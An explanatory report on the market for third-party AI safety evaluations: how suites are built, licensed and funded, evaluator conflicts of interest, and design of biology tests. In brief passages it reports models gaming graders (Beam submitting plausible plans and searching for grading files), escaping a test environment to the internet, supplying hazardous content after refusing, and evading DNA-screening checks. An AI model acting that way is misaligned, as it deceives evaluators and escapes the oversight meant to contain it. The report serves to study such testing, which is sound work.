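# Building, licensing and securing AI safety evaluations as a business, and handling dual-use biological content

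## What an evaluation suite is and how it is sold

*Developers*, the companies that train AI models, test their advanced models for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or help a person with little training work with a virus. Each such test is an *evaluation*. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and publish them in system cards, long technical documents released with the model. Developers can write their own evaluations, and they run most of the tests that appear in their system cards. But few people know virology or network intrusion well enough to write the questions, and people may doubt a company's tests of its own models. A small industry of outside organisations, or *evaluators*, therefore builds tests, runs them, or does both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent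 Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the leading developers currently choose and pay their own evaluators.

### The parts of a suite

An *evaluation suite* is a set of test tasks plus the environment, scoring rules and software needed to run them on a model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the harmless example of a model that books flights. The task presents a *scenario*, which consists of a situation, a goal and some materials. The model acts in an environment, in this case a booking system with a database. The answer key contains the scoring rules, which must include a check of the database because the model may write that it has booked the flight when no reservation exists. A careful builder also writes a reference solution, a known correct answer that passes every check, to prove that the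 task is solvable.

The *harness* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retries that let the model work on the task. A score depends on both the model and the harness, so a poor harness can make a dangerous model look safe. *Elicitation* is the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance. The *transcript* records everything the model writes and does during the task.

Biology suites have the same parts. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, mostly on working out why an experiment failed. Many suites also come with a human baseline, the scores of experts on the same questions. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test. Baselines cost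 money to produce, and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant for one study of how experts do on that test when they work as a group.

Some of these parts matter mostly to a business rival and some mostly to a person planning harm.

| Part | Worth to a competitor | Worth to someone planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | High: a developer can train on them, a rival evaluator can copy them | Some: they show which obstacles experts take seriously |
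| Answer key | High: it makes training to the test easy | High in biology: correct solutions that experts have checked |
| Environment | High in cybersecurity, where realistic networks take long to build | Usually low |
| Harness | High: it contains the evaluator's know-how in elicitation | Some: it can draw better work out of other models, and may include ways round safeguards |
| Transcripts | Some: successful ones can serve as training data | High wherever the model succeeded |
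| Human baseline | High: slow and expensive to repeat | Almost none |

Evaluators can easily underestimate how much hazardous material transcripts contain. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, the model sometimes wrote a refusal and then supplied part of the solution anyway. An evaluator that secured only the successful runs and treated refusals as safe would have left some of the hazardous material unprotected.

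### Dual-use material and information hazards

Something is *dual-use* if it serves legitimate work and can also cause serious harm. An *information hazard* is true information whose spread could enable harm. For example, opening a lock without its key is a dual-use skill because it helps both burglars and people who are locked out of their homes. An examiner who tests locksmiths on this skill has to write down the right answer for each lock to mark the papers. Those answers are an information hazard because burglars could use them if they leaked. Making the answers vaguer would reduce that risk but make the exam worse.

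Evaluators in biology face the same dilemma. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* calls expert troubleshooting inherently dual-use, because advice that fixes a vaccine researcher's experiment would also fix one run by someone who intends harm. Test builders can reduce the risk by choosing what to ask. SecureBio kept overtly hazardous material out of the Virology Capabilities Test. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes a suite for models that carry out biological tasks with software tools, makes it a design principle to measure dangerous capabilities "while minimizing information hazards". But *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide that Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published for a network of government AI institutes, accepts that effective measurement may need detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks.

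### Four ways of selling a test

The simplest sale is a fee for testing one model before its release. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows what such a test involves, whoever pays for it. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unfinished versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. SecureBio ran its question sets and agent tasks, had three of its biologists spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models, and then published its own report. In an arrangement like this, the evaluator keeps the suite and the developer gets the findings. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer could read the questions unless something stops it from logging them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside access has focused on the developer's security and mostly overlooked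 the evaluator's.

Under a licence, the customer receives a copy of the task set and runs it in-house as often as it likes. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes licensing to several leading developers as SecureBio's move towards "a more durable model". The evaluator pays its experts once and can sell the result many times, while the developer can test every intermediate version without giving an outside evaluator access. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it ran the Virology Capabilities Test and other tasks built by outside groups on several snapshots of the model, including one without its safety training. Each additional licensee increases the risk of a leak, because it holds its own copy of the content.

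A *hosted evaluation* avoids the extra copies. The evaluator keeps the test items, runs them itself and returns only results. SecureBio does this with some of its suites. It withholds solutions and scoring information from developers and reports summary statistics, so that a developer cannot pick out single tasks and optimise for them. The developer and evaluator can also divide the work. For two tests in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs delivery vehicles for gene therapy. Anthropic's models received unpublished biological sequences and made predictions about them. Dyno scored the answers, so Anthropic could see the questions but did not need the answer key. In one of the tests, a model could submit its predictions only once.

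In the last arrangement, the buyer commissions a dataset and owns it. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the test. OpenAI owns them and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI set aside as a *holdout set*, items that an evaluator keeps private to check scores on the rest. The company whose models are tested therefore owns most of the test. Whether that makes the scores unreliable depends on how OpenAI uses the questions, which outsiders have little means of checking.

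Contracts can mix these forms. Under a three-year contract with the European Commission, SecureBio (2026) is to integrate ready-made suites such as the Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's system and develop custom ones to fill gaps in coverage.

### Who the sellers are

Irregular is the clearest example of evaluation as a venture-funded business. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It tests what models can do in cyberattacks. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test, in which Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe, closed environment and instructs it to attack a target. Sometimes the goal is impossible, and Irregular scores the model on the techniques it tries. A test can run for days or weeks. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* announced $80 million of funding led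 by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and "millions in annual revenue". The September 2025 round valued the company at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

A year later Irregular was negotiating a new funding round at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*. It had about 50 employees and counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as customers. The negotiations followed a summer in which models had reached the open internet from its test environment. Revenue in the millions does not justify that valuation by itself, so the investors must expect the business to become much larger or to sell much more than tests. Nevo told Globes that the company already helps train its customers' models to be safer.

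SecureBio has no shareholders and draws its income from several sources. Mueller and Donoughe list licences, paid projects for developers, a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a part in a European contract. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025. The team also gives developers lists of dangerous topics, which they use to remove material from training data, so SecureBio may later test a model whose safeguards it helped to design. Under its own rules, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and never lets payment depend on the result.

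Science contractors sell skilled labour more than their own evaluation suites. Signature Science's *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* offers question writing, grading rubrics, attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour (red teaming), laboratory checks of AI-designed experiments, and studies of *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform with a model's help than without it. The company presents its question-and-answer pairs as suitable for both training and testing models. Selling them for both uses is awkward, because a question is no longer a fair test of a model that has trained on it. A single study can use several contractors. In one Anthropic trial, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants and the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded their work.

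Unlike the other evaluators, government institutes test models without relying on fees for income. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test OpenAI's models under partnerships that OpenAI describes as voluntary. Governments also influence the market by buying evaluations. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, distinguishes between evaluations developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies for themselves.

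### How much testing comes from outside

These organisations get more attention than their share of the work would suggest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and those organisations' funders. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for everybody else, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators work with several developers, and some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. The money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field, naming METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private specialists.

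The outside layer is thin, but the exact figure of 68% should carry little weight. The researchers could count only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer hires an outsider and leaves the work out of its system card, the outside share looks smaller than it is. Undisclosed funders could push the measured concentration either way. A count also gives a minor quiz the same weight as a test that decides a release. Some evaluations are hard to classify as inside or outside work. For example, Anthropic ran the long virology tasks in the Opus 5 card, but had developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science.

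### What secrecy protects

Disclosure is a problem for the whole trade because an evaluator can have three good reasons to keep a suite secret. The first is that the content may be dangerous. The second is that publication leads to *contamination*, in which test items or answers enter a model's training data, or the model finds them during the test, so its score overstates its ability. ISED's guide recognises both as reasons to withhold material, though its default is openness. The third reason is commercial, since customers won't pay to license a task set they can download for free.

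Any of the three reasons can lead a developer to withhold a suite. SecureBio's published rules allow it to withhold hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and require it to state whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. That statement helps a reader judge the result, but it does not identify the reason for the redaction. Mueller and Donoughe list both SecureBio's pathogen suite and its suite on everyday laboratory methods as non-public. The first covers work with pathogens that a panel of experts singled out as especially open to misuse. The second covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. Danger explains the secrecy of the pathogen suite well enough. For the suite on everyday methods, contamination and licence income seem more likely reasons, but an outsider cannot tell how much each of them counts.

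Keeping a test secret does not always make it better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. In the simulation, switching from public tests to private holdouts brought scores closer to what customers experienced on most tests, but moved them further away on a few. The model is stylised, and the paper presents it as a source of hypotheses. The result is still a reason to ask for evidence when an evaluator defends a closed suite only by saying that secrecy makes it more valid.

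Secrecy around an evaluation can extend beyond the test questions even when the content is harmless. FrontierMath's mathematics questions are kept private to protect the test, but the contract also restricted what Epoch AI could disclose about its arrangement with OpenAI. In a statement that appears with the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI conceded that it should have made openness towards the contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

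## Choosing who pays the evaluator

The obvious customer for a test of an AI model is the company that trained it. An evaluator that sells to this company has a *conflict of interest*, because it may have to criticise its own customer's product. Accountants and factory inspectors often have the same conflict. Some have lied for their clients, but a fee can distort a report even if every sentence in it is true.

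### How a fee can bend an honest result

Suppose an evaluator has five biology suites and four customers of equal size. One customer, a developer in a hurry to release a new model, wants it tested. Before testing, the two sides agree on which tests to run, which version of the model to use and how much time to allow, and the developer asks for only two suites. If the model is dangerous and each suite independently has a 50% chance of revealing it, all five suites would miss the danger about 3% of the time. With only two suites, the chance of missing it rises to 25%, even if the report on them is entirely accurate.

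Evaluators can also discard a test after running it. Harnesses break and scoring rules turn out to be wrong, so evaluators often have to decide whether a strange result is real. If they spend three days checking an alarming score and no time checking a reassuring one, they will throw out more alarming scores than reassuring ones, even if nobody intends it.

Developers often see a draft of the evaluation report, because it may contain confidential information, and they may suggest changes. "The model matched experts at fixing failed experiments" and "the model made further gains in laboratory troubleshooting" can describe the same score, but only the first would worry most readers. When the non-profit METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, it disclosed that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.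 METR approved the final text and took no payment, so developers can influence the wording even when they don't pay the evaluator.

The evaluator will want work next year, and losing one of its four customers would cost it a quarter of its revenue. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who hold shares in a developer or later take a job there.

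Developers can also refuse to give an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model, and the evaluator then can't test it before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between developers and evaluators as lopsided, with no uniform rules to correct it.

An evaluator can guard against some of this by settling its list of tests before it sees any scores, then publishing the list and noting which tests the developer refused. Readers would then see that three suites were missing. An evaluator will find it harder to keep its hope of another contract from biasing its work.

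### Evidence from pollution audits

These stories are plausible, but none of them proves that the choice of payer changes results. The best experimental evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

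The economists worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. At these plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so they no longer competed for the plants' business. Separate teams repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

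Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the change is more likely due to better incentives than to better auditors. The plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

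The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because it changed the assignment of auditors, the source of their pay, the checks on their work and their bonuses together. If developers paid into a common fund but still picked their own evaluators, they would be adopting only part of the Gujarat reform.

AI evaluation also differs from smoke measurement. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators with different harnesses can get different scores for the same model, and few laws or standards set a limit for those scores. The Gujarat auditors recorded false numbers, which repeat measurements can catch. In the invented example above, a second team would confirm the scores on the two suites and could easily overlook the other three. Anyone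 copying the Gujarat checks for AI would therefore have to check the scope as well as the scores.

### The options compared

Six arrangements are in use or under discussion, and evaluators often combine them.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | What the developer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | Income grows with demand, and the two sides can agree on it quickly | Scope, wording, access and the next contract |
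| Direct fee that never depends on the result | Removes the crudest reward for good news | The same |
| No payment | The evaluator has no income to lose | Scope, wording and access |
| Philanthropic grant | The evaluator can study questions that no customer would pay for | Access, and sometimes the donor's own wealth |
| Pooled industry fund | The developer neither picks nor pays its evaluator | Access, and the size of the fund |
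| Government contract | The buyer is not the company under test | Access, unless the law guarantees it |

SecureBio charges for some assessments and not for others, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. Readers could compare its reports on paying and non-paying companies, though with so few reports only a large difference would show. Buyers of evaluations should expect, at a minimum, a fee that never depends on the result. But even with such a fee, the evaluator has an incentive to please the developer, who can still informally make the next contract depend on this year's result.

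The best argument for fees is that they fund staff, speed and scale that grants have not. Testing a model in the few days before its release takes specialists who are already on the payroll, and long automated tests need a lot of computing power. Irregular can meet such costs from venture capital, while a typical research grant covers one study. Even Koivula and Tlaie, who want to end direct payment, concede that philanthropic money is unpredictable and too small for the job. A three-person evaluator with no conflicts of interest will miss dangers that a larger, paid competitor would find. Whether the extra testing outweighs the loss of trust depends on how easily outsiders can spot a biased result. At present they mostly can't, so fees need more safeguards than a one-line disclosure.

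The developer still controls access when the evaluator works unpaid. In November 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, agreed to a pilot of *embedded evaluation* at OpenAI, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks for six weeks. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce writes that its access in the pilot is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

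OpenAI made agreements with three other organisations at the same time, among them METR, which takes no funding from AI companies. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend), but got one large training run to study first. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than METR's proposal, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The METR case shows that a developer can narrow the scope of a test without paying for it. None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI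 replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Philanthropic funding may still come from people with a stake in AI developers. METR says it accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar charge against much of the field, citing shared donors, overlapping boards and people who move between evaluators, funders and developers. A donor who owns shares in a developer has a reason to prefer favorable results. But donors have less direct influence on a single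 report than customers do, because they usually don't negotiate its scope or read the draft.

A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat rules. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate off a company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

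Under the proposal, an evaluator would no longer lose repeat business for writing a harsh report. But each company would still decide whether to grant access, and a voluntary fund could shrink if its findings became embarrassing. The proposal also omits the random assignment and repeat measurements used in Gujarat. Both would be fairly easy to add. The fund could draw assessors by lot from those with the right expertise and pay a second team to redo a sample of the work.

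Government contracts, such as SecureBio's with the European Commission, also separate the buyer from the company being tested. A government can pay for tests that no developer would order and, unlike a private fund, can legally require developers to give access. But it can also lose interest after an election, or go easy on a company it regards as a national asset. The Oxford Martin School's *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends that governments support a market rather than do everything themselves, with accreditation for evaluators and help brokering their relationships with AI companies.

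### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also tried to write rules that work whoever pays. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist. SecureBio helped to write the standard and describes how it follows it under five headings:

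- Access and resources: SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for one without safeguards. It names the versions it received and says so publicly if they were not enough for a sound judgement.
- Conflicts of interest: the company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including shares held by the developer's competitors.
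- Autonomy: SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public report.
- Methods and results: readers learn which tests the evaluator ran, with which tools and settings, and what the scores were.
- Sensitive information: SecureBio withholds dangerous or proprietary material, but a developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

The standard does not forbid fees, so SecureBio can follow it while charging some of the companies it tests. It relies mainly on disclosure, which works only if the checklist covers the right things. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist does not. Under one item, evaluators disclose whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no,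 and so can someone with a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives a real example, in which one of the people on METR's assessment of Anthropic's AI research was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR's checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". The entry was accurate, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the job talks. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as the evidence, which suggests that METR disclosed the talks elsewhere. The example does not show that the talks changed any finding.

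Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not cover donors' stakes in AI companies or address evaluators' fear of losing future access. The checklist could easily close its gap on employment by covering jobs held in the past few years and any pending offers, and evaluators could agree to wait before joining a company they have just assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. The fear of losing access is harder to address because a checklist completed by the evaluator cannot require a developer to grant access again.

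### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning they covertly work against their developers' intentions. Until January 2026 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that gives a project its legal home. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) says it made the change because demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

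The change brought in investors, and the venture firm 50Y led the first round. Apollo set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and some of its research. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit, then bought that property at the valued price, so that donors' money did not simply become shareholders' assets.

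To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so mission directors would hold one vote in three, and two in six if the board grows to six. If the board decides by simple majority, mission directors can follow its discussions and argue for the mission, but the other directors can outvote them at either size.

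Separating the product team deals with only part of the conflict. Apollo planned to offer its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those companies also need its evaluations. A customer unhappy with a report could cancel its software contract. Selling monitors could also bias Apollo towards finding problems. In November 2026 Apollo placed six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). One of their tasks is to find out whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its controls. If they find that it often wouldn't, Apollo has a better case for selling monitors.

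There is still a good argument for the products. A company whose monitors run on real work sees failures that a test laboratory might never produce, and paying customers soon complain about a tool that doesn't work. But the argument depends on customers paying for the kind of safety that matters in the worst cases. Most buyers of a coding monitor want to avoid deleted databases and leaked passwords. If preventing those also teaches Apollo how to catch a scheming model, the income helps its mission. Otherwise the product team will gradually pull money and people away from the research. Apollo could let outsiders judge this by publishing how much of its revenue comes from companies it evaluates, and how much of that is for software. OpenAI has already agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there.

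### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was a business partner. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with the consulting firm Accenture, which was to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to expose flaws and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. If Anthropic spreads $1 billion evenly, it will spend $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected their fund to raise from any one company.

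Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but treats direct payment as a stopgap because no such system exists yet. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

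On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions. Embedded evaluators must be independent. At a minimum, no leading AI company can own or govern them, they can have no "other significant commercial business" with such a company, and no reward can depend on their findings. Developers should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They need protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of senior employees who do similar work.

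The letter does not name Accenture, but a joint business group is other significant business on any ordinary reading. Some signatories run or work for organisations that compete for this kind of role, so they have their own interest in the condition. It is still reasonable, because if Faculty finds a serious fault in Claude, the finding will reflect badly on a product that Faculty's parent company sells to clients and has trained thousands of people to use.

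Anthropic has not answered the letter on this point, but it has explained some of its thinking. In its September announcement, it argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform the evaluations. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet that standard and still fail the letter's, because a firm that large can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it. The update also named SecureBio as another evaluator and announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its results. Using several evaluators is the better part of Anthropic's approach, because an independent team might find what Accenture missed or played down. It would also help if Anthropic and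 Accenture published the value of their other business with each other and let someone other than Anthropic decide whether to renew the contract.

### Investors and buyers

Ownership can tie an evaluator to a developer more tightly than a contract, since a customer can leave but a shareholder gains or loses with the whole company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. Anthropic's rival OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors in November 2026. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but as Bak-Coleman notes, the standard's rule against control covers only the company under test, not its competitors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter, letting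 guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That work may be valuable, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the word "assessor" implies.

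The possibility of being bought affects an evaluator even if no sale follows. Founders and staff with shares may hope that one of the companies they test will buy the evaluator, and they know that a harsh report could put that company off. If a sale happens, the buyer may acquire the evaluator's unpublished tests and its knowledge of rival models. Developers that share secrets with a venture-funded evaluator therefore need to know what happens to those secrets if a competitor buys the evaluator.

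## Designing scenarios that customers will buy

A developer about to release a model wants evaluation results within days, scores that software can compute, and numbers it can compare with its rivals'. An evaluator wants to sell the same suite to other customers. These preferences influence seven design choices: the threat, the actor behind it, the task, its realism, the scoring, the human baseline and the budget. Some of the preferences also help safety. A quick test, for example, can cover every intermediate version of a model and give results before the release.

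### From threat to score

Developers have most reason to pay for tests of threats that their own safety policies name, because the results help decide which safeguards a model needs. A test for a threat that no policy names has no obvious buyer. SecureBio prepares for new threats by building each test to measure one capability and combining several tests to cover one route to an attack, as Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio can recombine the tests if the threat changes and sell each one to many customers.

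The weakness of this modular design is that scores on separate steps don't determine the odds of completing the whole route. Suppose an attack needs five steps and a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. With one attempt per step, it would complete all five about 33% of the time. With the same five scores, someone who can recognise a failed step and try it up to three times would succeed about 96% of the time.

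The actor may be a novice, a trained biologist or the model working alone. Testing novices costs the most because the evaluator has to recruit people and watch them work. The evaluator also has to decide whether to assume that the actor can get around the model's safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a task in which a model tries to get DNA orders past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences. OpenAI's planned launch version refused the task. A version without trained refusals set a new record on it, although the approach it found would be inconvenient in practice. A developer that supplies only the launch version learns how well the model refuses, but very little about what a person could do after breaking the safeguards.

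Developers also use comparisons with rivals to justify a release. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection rates the biological risk of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially add to the danger from comparable open models. Reflection based the rating partly on a small trial, without laboratory work, of whether Beam helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, does. The comparison is relevant because withholding Beam would do little good if Kimi K3 gives the same help. But if every developer measures its model against the latest rival, the danger can grow a lot through small steps that don't look serious individually. Developers also need a safety threshold that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

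Short written questions suit customers best, because a developer can run hundreds of them on every version of a model. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that in mid-2025 automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. More realistic tests, such as laboratory studies, are harder to sell because they are slow and expensive, and developers who run them in different laboratories can't easily compare their results. Evaluators in biology also limit realism on purpose when they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as dangerous ones.

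Of the features customers prefer, automatic scoring helps safety most, because it leaves the evaluator fewer chances to explain away an alarming result. *ABC-Bench* lists objective scoring and high throughput among its seven design principles. But a scoring program checks only what its author thought of, and models can tailor their answers to those checks. On a DNA screening task, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would check only one part of its answer, so it submitted a merely plausible plan for the other. A jury of three other AI models gave these answers little or no credit. Beam also searched the test environment for files about grading but, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, found nothing useful.

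Customers like a human baseline because "better than most virologists" is easier to act on than a bare percentage. The evaluator can pay for the baseline once and reuse it with every client. A baseline is good for safety if the human experts had a fair chance to do well. If they were rushed or had to work with unfamiliar tools, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is the safer mistake before a release, but models also pass a low baseline sooner, and developers then learn little from the comparison.

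### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test meets most of these commercial demands, and its builders still took a lot of care over the questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the process. SecureBio recruited virologists, some of them at a virology conference, who had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without authors and reviewers knowing each other's identities. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322, of which 221 include an image.

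The builders therefore discarded more than a third of what the experts wrote. A contractor paid per question would have reason to keep most of it. Customers can guard against this by asking how many questions a supplier rejected and why.

The virologists' low average of 22.1% in their own specialties is partly due to strict scoring. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A virologist who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right about 23% of the time. At 90% accuracy per statement, the score would be 53%. So the experts may be right about most statements in their field, and a model with twice their score may make about half as many mistakes.

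OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the median virologist, and it was released in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available. SecureBio suggests that models score so well partly because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. Models have learned from the whole field's writing and are good at finding such a consensus, while a single expert knows only part of that writing. SecureBio also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions. If the models are right about some of these, a model would have to answer them incorrectly to get a perfect score.

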